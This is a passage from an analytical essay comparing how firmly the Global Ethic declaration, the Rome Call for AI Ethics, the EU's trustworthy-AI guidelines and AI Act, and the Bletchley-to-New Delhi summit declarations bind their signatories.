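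Swidler wrote his own declaration, which suggests what a less cautious drafter might have included. A group of Jewish, Christian and Muslim scholars had commissioned it in January 1992, a month before Gómez-Ibáñez went to Tübingen. The 1995 version of Swidler's *Universal Declaration of a Global Ethic* gives men and women equal rights in "living out or dissolving marriage", and all adults a say in choosing their leaders. It also calls for equal access to every leadership position for which people's talents qualify them, which conflicts with the practice of any religion that reserves its offices for men. It mentions the "exploding human population" but, like the 1993 declaration, leaves out abortion and euthanasia.

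Swidler could be more specific partly because he was not collecting signatures. The Dialogue Institute, which distributes both texts, describes his as a template for communities to draft their own ethic and Küng's as a draft for people to sign. In *Toward a universal declaration of a global ethic* (2004), Swidler was still asking religious and civic groups to send him their versions so that someone could eventually combine them. He thought a document "merely handed down from above" would lack the support of the people it was supposed to guide.

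### The debate in Chicago

The delegates in Chicago had a similar complaint. According to Zovkić, the organisers invited 241 religious and spiritual leaders to consider the declaration over three days but asked them not to debate or vote on it paragraph by paragraph. They knew from experience how hard it is for so varied a group to produce a text that suits everyone, so they wanted a general discussion followed by a recommendation. The programme, the Council for a Parliament of the World's Religions' *Parliament of Worlds Religion* (1993), lists the declaration as to be offered "for endorsement by Assembly participants". A Hinduism Today (1993) editorial complained that podium speeches had taken up the three private afternoon sessions, when the leaders needed to talk among themselves.

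Hinduism Today's *Toward a Global Ethic*, which introduces the text, reports that the leaders did not accept the declaration "as is". They thought it needed more work to reflect divergent views, and they wanted to help write it rather than merely sign it. Küng gives a more favourable account, in which the delegates discussed the declaration and the great majority signed. The two accounts are compatible. Gómez-Ibáñez remembers leaders repeatedly saying that they signed because the world desperately needed evidence of ethical agreement, and they could want to provide that evidence even if they thought the text was unfinished.

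Some objections concerned the content. David Ramage, who chaired the Parliament's board, told reporters that delegates thought the text ignored "hurts about which they care passionately" and that others wanted it to be "less Western". He declined to elaborate. Hinduism Today's editorial praised the decision not to mention God but called the result "dogmatic and imperious".

At the leaders' request, the *Declaration Toward a Global Ethic* was retitled *Towards a Global Ethic: An Initial Declaration* to make clear that it was open to correction. Little else seems to have changed. In a talk the following March, Gómez-Ibáñez described the current version as the one that the Parliament's trustees had approved in late July 1993, more than a month before the debate. Unlike the reluctant parties in Underdal's law, these leaders could only withhold their signatures. A year earlier, Küng had already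 left out the sentences he guessed they would be most likely to reject.

Some groups withheld their support because of the other participants, not the wording. None of the Jewish groups at the Parliament signed on the final Saturday, in protest at the presence of Louis Farrakhan, the leader of the Nation of Islam, though they said they did not object to the content. The Greek Orthodox Diocese of Chicago had already withdrawn because neo-pagans were taking part.

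Counts of the signatures vary. Gómez-Ibáñez says more than a hundred leaders signed during the Parliament, Kosmos Journal's introduction to Küng's *Toward a Global Ethic* (1993) gives 143, and McCann gives "some 240". The highest figure may be a count of participants, since it is very close to the number of leaders invited.

Everyone who signed the declaration did so as an individual. The Los Angeles Times reported that delegates were "personally endorsing the document" and that their signatures did not bind their religious bodies, although participants hoped for formal recognition later. It would therefore be hard to hold the Archdiocese of Chicago, for example, to the declaration, because the archdiocese had not signed it. Küng was certain that Cornelio Sommaruga, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, would also have signed if the neutrality of his office had allowed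 it, but the Red Cross took the possible consequences of a signature seriously enough to forbid one.

### What people have done with it since

The Parliament made its one substantial revision in 2018, when it added a fifth directive, on sustainability and care for the Earth. Its command is "You shall not be greedy!" Some of its duties are softer than those of 1993 because they are qualified. People should help others "to the best of our ability" and reduce their environmental impact "as much as we can". But it also contains a duty "to change our practices, and to moderate our lifestyles", which applies directly to the people making the declaration.

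The Parliament's trustees approved the addition after months of consultation, so not every original signatory had to accept it. The subject was also fairly safe. The 1993 text had already called "ruthless destruction of the biosphere" an outrage, and the Parliament justified the new directive by pointing to agreement that had emerged since. The declaration still left out abortion, euthanasia and the other disputed questions. The new directive draws on "religious, spiritual, and cultural traditions" where the older ones cite "great ancient religious and ethical traditions", which may be a small concession to those who had found the text too Western.

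The declaration's most practical use is probably in education. The foundation Küng set up invites schools to become Global Ethic Schools. Weltethos' *Global Ethic Standards* describes these as schools where teachers, pupils and parents build a school culture around the declaration's values. Schools have timetables and staff, so the programme can continue without the signatories' attention.

In 1993, the attempt to move from shared principles to specific guidance failed for lack of agreement. For its next gathering, in Cape Town in 1999, the Parliament prepared *A Call to the Guiding Institutions* to apply the ethic to particular areas of public life. Braybrooke, in *Interfaith's Foundational Document*, says that the discussions there "remained rather general" because few experts in the relevant fields attended.

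Küng also took the idea to politicians, drafting a Universal Declaration of Human Responsibilities for the InterAction Council, a group of former heads of state and government led by the former German chancellor Helmut Schmidt. The council published it in 1997. Human rights organisations, including Amnesty International, objected that governments could use a list of duties as an excuse to restrict people's rights. The 1993 declaration shows why they might worry. It describes people who work in the mass media as "duty-bound to objectivity" and denies them any right to "manipulate public opinion". An editor can ignore this as a moral appeal from religious leaders, but a government that licenses newspapers could use the same vague words to close one. Giving such a text more force without making it more precise would therefore mostly help whoever gets to interpret it.

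### The critics and the replies

Küng feared that followers of India's religions would dismiss the declaration as a typical Western document if it merely repeated the language of human rights. Zovkić reports that some followers of non-Christian religions in Asia and Africa found it too European and Christian anyway. McCann describes the declaration's four directives as roughly equivalent to four of the Ten Commandments.

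Defenders reply that the content appears everywhere. McCann points to parallels between the directives and teachings in Buddhism, Islam and other traditions, and Swidler lists versions of the Golden Rule from Confucius, the *Mahabharata*, the rabbi Hillel and many others. These parallels are good evidence that the principles are widely shared, but not that a Confucian or Yoruba author would have chosen the same four directives or put them in the same order. Hinduism Today noted that Shinto, Taoism and Confucianism were "hardly there" in Chicago and that African traditions were conspicuously absent, so the people best placed to suggest alternatives had little chance to do so.

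Che Nordin, who teaches Islamic studies in Malaysia, disputes the claim of consensus. Küng named only a few of the scholars he consulted and did not explain how he chose them, and signatures cannot commit religions that have their own authorities. Che Nordin also identifies a point of disagreement that Küng did not exclude. The signatories endorse the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes the freedom to change one's religion, and he considers this freedom incompatible with Islamic rulings on apostasy. If he is right that many Muslims would reject it, this is one of the few places where the declaration would require a religious community to accept something it does not already teach.

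Others think the text is too thin. McCann cites the Catholic ethicist David Hollenbach, who argues that it is not enough to show that every tradition professes the Golden Rule, because the traditions have wavered over what it means and whom it protects. The Nautilus Institute's *A global ethic* defends the declaration as "the minimum of what the world already has in common now" and an invitation to act on it. Braybrooke reports the blunter charge that such statements make their signatories feel good and achieve very little. He answers with Küng's argument that fifty years earlier few people would have believed that smoking would be banned in many public places. The example shows how much moral attitudes can change, but smoking bans are laws with inspectors and fines, and Gómez-Ibáñez says that the values in the Global Ethic were never intended for "legislation or litigation". Braybrooke concedes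 that it is hard to assess what the declaration has achieved.

Robert Muller, a former assistant secretary-general of the United Nations whom Küng had thanked for his encouragement during the drafting, thought the 1993 Parliament fell short of its mission because it did not create a permanent body. Braybrooke says nobody has yet answered this criticism. Muller argued that an international secretariat or "a world spiritual agency" would give religious leaders staff who worked together every day and advised them on what to do next. Some organisers had hoped for something similar. The Christian Research Institute's *The 1993 Parliament of the World's Religions* quotes one trustee, Asad Hussain, as "very much in favor of a United Nations of Religions".

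The Parliament did become a lasting organisation, and Weltethos' *A Celebration of Tolerance and Diversity* (2023) counts eight further gatherings since 1993. These keep the text in circulation, but they are a poor substitute for an office that takes complaints. Swidler came closer to such an office when he proposed a permanent research centre where experts from the major religions would answer new ethical questions as people submitted them. But he intended its answers to carry weight only through their "inherent persuasiveness", so a religious leader who found one unpersuasive could have ignored it.

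## What the words of the Rome Call commit its signatories to

Unlike Küng's declaration, the Rome Call has the signatures of companies that make the products in question. Some of them also helped draft it. According to Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican Joined Religious Leaders to Change the Narrative* (2024), the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Italian government wrote the text with technology companies, including Microsoft and IBM. The article does not record what either company asked for, so the soft passages may be concessions to them or may just be the Academy's preferred wording.

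The Rome Call of 28 February 2020 is a few pages long. It has an introduction, sections on ethics, education and rights, and a closing list of six principles. The one sentence that describes what the signatories will do comes just before the list.

### A desire to work together

In that sentence, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote "algor-ethics", which the Pontifical Academy for Life defines as the ethical use of AI according to the six principles. A desire is difficult to breach, because a company could sell a product that fails all six principles and still want to work with others on ethical AI. Even if it stopped attending the meetings, it could attribute its absence to a lack of time.

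People who describe the Call often make it sound firmer than it is. The introduction to a booklet edition, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethic* (2020), describes the signatories as "committed to request" AI that serves every person. That promise is natural for a church or a ministry but odd for a company that builds AI, which would be making the request to itself. A background note in the Academy's press release on Salesforce's signature goes further, stating that signatories "commit to following the principles". The Call itself does not contain those words, which would make violating a principle a breach of promise.

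Two of the original signatories also understood the Call differently. In statements on the RenAIssance Foundation's *Speeches* page, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president, said that endorsing the Call entailed "a relevant engagement in terms of costs and industrial commitment". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, was closer to the text when he called it an important step in promoting a "conversation".

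### What would breach each principle

If a signatory had promised to follow the principles, as the Salesforce press release describes, some principles would rule out identifiable conduct and others would rule out almost nothing.

The transparency principle reads "in principle, AI systems must be explainable". The opening words could mean that explainability is the general rule, or that an explanation need only be possible in theory. Almost all software would satisfy the second reading, because an engineer with enough time could trace every calculation inside a large neural network, though the result would be useless to someone whose loan application the network had rejected. The principle also does not require anyone to give an explanation, so a bank could have an explainable system and still refuse to discuss its decisions.

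Inclusion means that the needs of all human beings "must be taken into consideration". A company meets this requirement even if it considers adding captions for deaf users and decides against it because of the cost. To show a breach, a critic would have to prove that nobody had thought about the matter. The rest of the principle sets the goal of offering everyone "the best possible conditions" to express themselves and develop, which is impossible to achieve or measure.

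The responsibility principle identifies who has to act. "Those who design and deploy" AI must proceed "with responsibility and transparency", and this includes Microsoft and IBM. A company that knew of a dangerous fault and hid it from customers would breach the principle on any reasonable reading. In less extreme cases, the company can choose what to be transparent about. It could, for example, publish its intentions but keep its test results private.

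The impartiality principle, "do not create or act according to bias", is the strictest of the six if taken literally. It has no qualifier, so any measurable bias would be a breach, and every signatory that sells AI has probably committed one. In practice, much depends on the definition of bias, which the Rome Call does not give. A system usually cannot satisfy every statistical measure of fairness at once, so a company accused of bias under one measure can often point to another on which it does well.

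A firmer promise to follow the reliability principle would not make it easier to apply. The principle is circular, and it requires only that systems be "able to" work reliably, so a vendor whose product fails in use could argue that it had worked in the laboratory.

The principle of security and privacy comes closest to an ordinary legal duty. Systems must "work securely and respect the privacy of users", and a company that left its customers' conversations on an unprotected server would break it. But the principle protects only users, not someone whose face a police camera scans in the street or someone whose photographs a company collected to train the system behind the camera.

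### The stricter summary

Near the end of the booklet the Academy restates the principles in shorter sentences. Most of these are stricter than the principles they summarise.

| Principle | Wording of the summary | Conduct that would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Systems "must be understandable to all" | Selling a system that some people cannot understand |
| Inclusion | Systems "must not discriminate against anyone" | Using a hiring tool that marks applicants down for being women |
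| Responsibility | "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does" | Blaming the software for a harmful decision and naming nobody who answers for it |
| Impartiality | Systems "must not follow or create biases" | Selling face recognition that misidentifies one ethnic group more often |
| Reliability | "AI must be reliable" | Still unclear |
| Security and privacy | Systems must "be secure and respect the privacy of users" | Leaving users' conversations on an unprotected server |

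The change to the responsibility principle is the most useful because it lets an injured person ask for the name of whoever is responsible. The change to transparency is less helpful because it replaces a rule that almost no system breaks with one that almost no modern system could meet. Companies are likely to treat a standard they cannot meet as a slogan.

Religious organisations still quote the stricter set. In June 2026, Religions for Peace's *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026) listed the principles in nearly this form and finally explained reliability, as "consistent, accurate, and trustworthy results". A company could test for consistency and accuracy, but no company has signed that summary, and the 2020 wording remains the text of the Call.

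### Firmer sentences outside the principles

Several sentences in the sections on ethics and rights are more demanding than anything in the list. One reads, "each person must be aware when he or she is interacting with a machine". An operator who gave a chatbot a human name and had it tell callers it was a person would clearly breach this, and a caller could prove it with a recording.

Another sentence forbids using AI "to exploit people in any way", especially the most vulnerable. This obligation could hardly be stronger, but it is less precise. If a gambling company used AI to find the customers least able to stop betting, many people would call it exploitation, but the company would call it personalised marketing.

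The Rome Call says that "new forms of regulation must be encouraged" for technologies with a higher risk to human rights, and gives facial recognition as the example. It does not ask for a ban or a pause. A company that lobbied against every proposed law would be acting against the text, but one that lobbied for a weak law to prevent a strict one could say that it was encouraging regulation.

The Rome Call also includes a "duty of explanation". It begins tentatively, saying it will be essential "to consider some form of" this duty, but then requires systems to be able to give individuals information about the logic behind decisions. The rejected loan applicant would get more from this requirement than from the transparency principle.

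The six principles include none of these points, and the sponsors express a desire to work together only on ethical AI as those principles define it. The Call's clearest sentences therefore fall outside even this soft commitment. Signing a document normally implies agreement with all of it, so a campaigner could still fairly quote the sentence about machines to a signatory whose chatbot posed as a person. The signatory could reply that the commitment technically doesn't cover that sentence, though it might be embarrassed to say so.

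### What the text leaves out

AI and Faith, an organisation that brings religious perspectives to AI ethics, compared the Call with statements from more than 30 other organisations. Its *AI and Ethics*, by its research director, identifies over 40 categories of principle across the statements. Many are missing from the Call, which was one of the shorter and less explanatory statements. The most serious gap was accountability, because the Call sets out no consequences for signatories that violate a principle. The European Commission's expert group on AI had included auditing, the reporting of negative impacts and redress for people harmed in its 2019 guidelines, so the drafters in Rome had a model.

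The Call also has no provision for handling complaints or expelling a signatory. It does not require signatories to report on what they have done, but the RenAIssance Foundation, which Pope Francis set up in April 2021 to spread the Call, asks prospective members to do so. According to the foundation's *Join Us* page, organisations must make "concrete commitments" to apply the principles, promote them to potential signatories, give the Call visibility and "commit to report the initiatives undertaken". These conditions are firmer than the Call itself, but the page sets no date or format for the reports and names no one to check them.

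The Foundation also wants organisations that "have not implemented policies or undertaken actions" incompatible with the principles. This could keep an unsuitable applicant out, but it does not cover a member that adopts such a policy later. The Foundation asks, too, for organisations that have already shown through concrete actions that they want to invest in AI ethics. That makes sense for a campaign seeking credible supporters, but it builds selection bias into the membership.

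AI and Faith compares the principles to the biblical commandment to rest on the Sabbath, which forbids work without defining it. Rabbis later set out 39 categories of forbidden work, and religious authorities still issue rulings as new technologies appear. The example shows that a vague principle can become a detailed code once a community accepts people who can interpret it, but the Call's signatories have not accepted any such interpreters.

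The research director's criticism that the Call lacks principles on education and human rights is weaker. The body of the Call has passages on both subjects, and adding topics would not commit signatories to more if the wording stayed as soft. The complaint that the Call has no precept against harming people is stronger. Its sentence on exploitation covers only some harms, since a weapon can kill people without exploiting them.

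The Rome Call does not mention weapons. The closest passage expresses the hope that AI can help to "build and maintain international peace", and the only measure it attaches to this is "robust digital security".

The Call also leaves out God. AI and Faith finds this puzzling in a document from the Vatican and suggests citing Deuteronomy, which requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet round the roof so that nobody falls off. The drafters cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, told Religion News Service that nothing in the Call is written from the viewpoint of one religion. Andrea Ciucci, a Catholic priest who helped to organise the signing in Hiroshima, gave a practical reason for avoiding theology when religions meet: "we will never get out of it alive". The 1993 drafters had made much the same choice, and here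 too it probably did little to weaken the commitments, since a parapet rule can bind a builder who does not believe in God. Leaving out weapons weakened them more, because it excluded a whole field of conduct.

### Who has signed since 2020

Paglia signed in February 2020 with Smith of Microsoft, John Kelly of IBM, Qu Dongyu of the FAO and Paola Pisano, the Italian innovation minister. The rector of Sapienza University of Rome, the city's largest university, was due to formalise its participation that October, according to the university's *Sapienza joins Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020). The Notre Dame Tech Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* describes a summit two years later at which eight universities signed. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Catholic sponsors on 10 January 2023, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *press release* listings.

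Cisco signed the Rome Call on 24 April 2024, as the Holy See Press Office announced in *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024). Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for the Church of England six days later, according to Light of Truth. Sixteen more religious leaders signed in Hiroshima on 10 July, and Qualcomm and Salesforce signed in 2025.

Smaller organisations have joined since. The RenAIssance Foundation's *civil society* page added the Ursuline Academy, a Dallas girls' school, in November 2025, and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya and the Roya Institute for Global Justice on 29 January 2026. In early December 2026, Salesforce was still the latest technology company to appear in the Rome Call website's news. The Academy's list of "global technology leaders" among earlier signatories included Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or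 Google.

New signatories join a finished text, so they cannot ask for a weaker one, as parties to a consensus negotiation can. But the Academy has not used the growing membership to ask more of the early signatories either. It addressed generative AI in a separate document.

### The Hiroshima Addendum and the Hiroshima Appeal

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, presented that document, available as Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, on 9 July 2024, the day before the signing. It applies each principle to systems that generate text, images, sound or video. The transparency principle becomes much more precise, because whatever a machine generates, however lifelike, "must be immediately recognizable to each user". An unlabelled synthetic video of a politician would breach this. A writing tool whose output carries no mark might too, if "user" includes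 the people who later read the text.

The Addendum replaces "Responsibility" with "Accountability", the word that AI and Faith had found missing from the Call. The passage is about misinformation, however, not holding signatories to account. It calls for standards that certify the source of digital content and a reliable way to trace its history, but does not specify who should create them. The remaining principles are softer: reliability "requires special attention", and tools must "be able to be inclusive" of different cultures and languages. The Vatican's announcement describes Benanti presenting the Addendum and religious leaders signing the Call, but does not mention signatures on the Addendum.

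The other document from the gathering, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal*, deals with war. It describes attacks by autonomous weapons without human judgment and warns that countries might leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI. It expresses "grave concerns" about this and urges the international community to take "the steps necessary" as quickly as possible, but doesn't name any. It calls for total abolition only of weapons of mass destruction, above all nuclear weapons. Finally, it asks for a worldwide commitment to use AI only for good and "to avoid its use to harm or destroy life". Taken literally, this would exclude AI from weapons altogether, and a company that adopted it would have to give up a good deal of military business.

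It is doubtful that any company did. The Vatican attributes the Appeal to the four partners that organised the event: the Pontifical Academy for Life, Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the interreligious commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. (Religion News Service reported that Benanti presented it, possibly confusing it with the Addendum.) The text is less clear. The Appeal describes its authors as "religious leaders from diverse backgrounds", but in the same sentence they make their call "along with" members of the Japanese parliament and representatives of the United Nations, universities, business and civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Cisco had people in Hiroshima, so a generous reading might include them. But the Appeal does not name them, and none of the statements that their executives gave the Vatican for the event mentions weapons.

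Pope Francis (2024) went further than the Appeal in *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines*, a message that Paglia read aloud to the participants. He repeated what he had told G7 leaders a month earlier, that governments should reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons "and ultimately ban their use", because "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

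The demands at Hiroshima became stricter as fewer parties had to accept them. Companies and religions had signed a Call that does not mention weapons, four religious organisations expressed concern about autonomous weapons, and the pope, who needed nobody's agreement, asked for a ban. Underdal's law would predict this pattern, but the case is weak evidence for the law because the Call was four years old by then and its drafters may have had other subjects in mind.

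### What signatories say they have done

IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency predate the Call and, according to IBM, propose all six of its principles. Microsoft published six principles of its own in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These match the Call's list almost one for one, except that Microsoft had "accountability" where the Call has "responsibility". In terms of the five-party example, both companies had already committed on paper to the level of the text, whatever their practice.

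When Cisco joined, Paglia spoke of combining "the already present corporate commitment" with the Call's principles. Salesforce's president, Sabastian Niles, said that signing was "deepening" a commitment to trusted AI and mentioned Agentforce, the company's product for running AI agents, but did not say the company would change it. In Hiroshima, IBM (2024) renewed its commitment and cited the Call and the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, as efforts that bring developers and researchers together. None of these statements identifies a product, contract or internal policy that a company changed because of the Call. Microsoft based its 2025 withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit on its own terms of service.

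Companies do not announce every internal decision, so an engineer may have influenced one by citing the Call. The reports the Foundation asks for would be the natural place to record such a case, but the cause would still be hard to establish. Rossi told Religion News Service that technology companies' clients increasingly want reassurance about bias, discrimination and privacy. If IBM tested its products more carefully after 2020, it may have been responding to its customers.

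Most of the activity traceable to the Call is work to promote it. IBM has supported the Vatican's outreach to universities, and its research director, Darío Gil, spoke at the Notre Dame signing. Universities agreed to share their knowledge to further the responsible use of AI. The Foundation reached an agreement with the United Nations' University for Peace in March 2026, and in November the Academy signed one with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, its partner in Hiroshima. These are effects in the strict sense, since they would hardly have happened without the Call, and they have continued under Paglia's successor, Renzo Pegoraro. But they concern what people say about AI ethics, and would make no difference to a loan applicant or a person under surveillance until somebody used the principles to make a decision.

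### What the Vatican asks for in its own name

The Vatican has published more demanding texts since 2020, none of which needed a company's signature. *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 document from two Vatican departments, contains a warning against lethal autonomous weapons. On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to a commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical's main advance is its scope and authority, because it makes AI part of the Church's social doctrine. That authority applies to Catholics, but Microsoft's shareholders are free to ignore it, along with the pope's views on weapons.

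A week before the encyclical appeared, Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, told reporters that a code of ethics would not be enough because technology companies "would manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it as they please" (Catholic News Service, *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*, 2026). He cited the many charters of human rights and asked, "who has abided by them?" Staglianò did not single out the Rome Call, but his criticism applies to it. He called instead for a change in "the human heart", which would be even harder for outsiders to verify than compliance with a code.

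Pegoraro, who runs the academy responsible for the Call, was more satisfied with it. On the day the encyclical came out, he told a conference organised with the consulting firm Deloitte that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today" (RenAIssance Foundation, *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human*, 2026). He may have meant that events had confirmed the need for such principles, which could be true even if no signatory had followed them.

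The encyclical has already inspired another joint text. Inter Press Service's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026) reports that Nobel laureates, former heads of state, scientists, religious leaders and campaigners signed a "Rome Declaration for a Disarmed and Disarming Peace" in Rome's city hall in July 2026. The declaration addresses nuclear war, which the Rome Call does not address, and the article lists no technology companies among the groups that adopted it.

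The Vatican also uses AI itself, and it can set binding rules for that use without negotiating with anyone outside. In May 2026 it announced a commission on AI whose tasks include policies on AI use within the Holy See. *Pope Leo XIV*, by the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, names the Dicastery as the commission's coordinator for the first year and lists the Pontifical Academy for Life among its members. The Academy could therefore ask the commission to turn the Call's sentence about machines into a rule for the Vatican's own chatbots.

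## How prohibitions and deadlines drop out of negotiated AI texts

It is unclear whether any company asked for the Rome Call's soft wording. The drafting of the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) is easier to follow, because a member of the expert group that wrote them complained publicly about what his colleagues had removed.

### Red lines and critical concerns

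Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, spent months drafting "red lines" for the guidelines with Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando. They were meant as non-negotiable statements of what nobody should do with AI in Europe. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed published the week the guidelines came out, Metzinger mentions lethal autonomous weapons, governments scoring their citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. He writes that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, gently asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" too. By his account, the group deleted three of the proposed lines and weakened the rest, which became "critical concerns".

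The new label weakened the obligation. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* explains that the final version deals with "tensions" between ethical principles, which developers are supposed to weigh, and that they should document their compromises. A red line against citizen scoring would have required a city government to drop its scheme, whereas under the published wording it can argue that it considered the problem and recorded its reasons. About three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) objected in slides for the European Parliament that there can be situations in which "no ethically acceptable trade-offs are available".

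Metzinger blames industry. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and AlgorithmWatch counts 26, or half, if lobbying associations are included. Only four were experts in ethics. Industry therefore had enough members to be in a position to block the red lines, but companies were not all on the same side, since Bergmann worked for a company. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), who helped Metzinger write some late passages that the group did not use, shares his disappointment. He was not a member of the group, however, so his agreement is not a second eyewitness account.

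Other members were happier. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, had helped lead work on the guidelines' assessment list, a set of questions for developers. In the association's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a breakthrough because such a diverse group had produced it, and welcomed the plan to test the list in practice. A defender of this approach could add that an untested prohibition may ban the wrong thing. Even Metzinger thought the guidelines were the world's best on the subject, though he was not proud of them. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat on the group, wanted the Commission itself to decide "what Europe's red lines are".

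In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the same experts published policy recommendations that did call for a ban on mass scoring of individuals. Access Now still found them short on "safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms". The recommendations were for governments and EU institutions, while the guidelines were for people who develop and use AI, including the companies in the group. Members may have found it easier to propose a ban for others to enact than to put one in their own code of conduct.

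### What came back as law

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the prohibitions in Article 5, which include citizen scoring, have applied since February 2025. The Act bans AI that rates people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to harmful treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. The ban covers companies as well as public authorities, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This ban is far more precise than a "critical concern", but narrower than a simple "no scoring" rule would have been, since a bank can still score borrowers on their past repayments.

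A prohibition on autonomous weapons did not reappear in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, because the Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The Act also does not ban AI that people cannot understand or control. It requires human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months.

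The guidelines had also raised concerns about identifying people with AI and about systems that pass for human. Article 5 bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as finding kidnap victims or preventing a terrorist attack. Systems that pass for human are still legal, but a duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine took effect in August 2026. Legislators also banned some practices not among Metzinger's published examples, including the use of software to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

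Majority voting probably helped. The European Parliament and the member states can pass such a law over a minority's objections, and it then applies to companies that never agreed to it. The influence of Metzinger's draft on the law is harder to judge. Social scoring in China was already notorious by 2019, and the Commission might have proposed a ban without the group's advice.

### Four summits

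No legislature enacted the declarations from the AI summits, the intergovernmental meetings that Britain started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The official texts are the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023); the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which also reproduces a longer ministerial statement; the Paris statement on the Canadian Prime Minister's website (2025); and the New Delhi declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

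| Text | Endorsers | Risks named | Prohibition | Dated task | Body charged with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation; "catastrophic" harm | None | None, apart from meeting again in 2024 | None; further summits |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | A "broad range of risks", not specified | None | None | None; support for national AI safety institutes |
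| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades oversight, deceives or copies itself | None | Proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit | None; safety institutes to share methods |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; later 61 countries | Information integrity, market concentration, digital divides, effects on jobs and energy | None | None | None; refers to a planned UN dialogue and scientific panel |
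| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Unspecified "security aspects"; demand for energy and resources | None | None | None; voluntary platforms |

The four summits produced no prohibitions, and the two late drafts that the Council of the EU circulated to its members contain none. Unlike the expert group, the governments may never have had a red line to remove.

In Seoul, ministers set a deadline for identifying thresholds, the points at which an AI model's capabilities would make the risk severe unless someone took precautions. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be an obvious candidate. The ministers planned to identify these thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the Paris summit. This wording is heavily hedged, since a government could produce no proposals and still have had the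 ambition. But it allowed outsiders to check whether there were any proposals by the time of the summit.

The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. It commends the earlier summits, notes "the voluntary commitments launched there" and turns to other priorities. In Seoul, companies had promised to set their own thresholds. The ministers had not made any person or organisation responsible for the governments' proposals, so nobody had to explain what had happened to them.

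The Paris text also lost a reference to mapping AI governance at the last minute. In the draft of 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the participants reported that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version, they only take note of "efforts and discussions" in international forums. The mapping would hardly have constrained anyone, but it might have shown which areas nobody governed. A footnote in the draft limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so the governments had excluded weapons from the start. A separate Paris statement dealt with human oversight in warfare.

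The New Delhi declaration no longer contains the words "risk" or "safety", while "voluntary" appears ten times. Its endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" platforms, playbooks and principles that others have prepared. Dawn reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated nine days before the declaration, is nearly identical to it, so any bargaining over the substance must have taken place before then.

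### How many signed in New Delhi

Reports of the number of signatories range from 86 to 91, mostly because they date from different days and count different things. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, 88 in total. The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its headline describes all 88 as countries.

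Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Indian embassy in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives an intermediate list of 89 names, which includes Bangladesh but not the other two. The foreign ministry's list now has 92, with the addition of Colombia. Governments could join after the summit simply by adding their names, which suggests that they had to change little in order to sign.

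### Why the United States refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi

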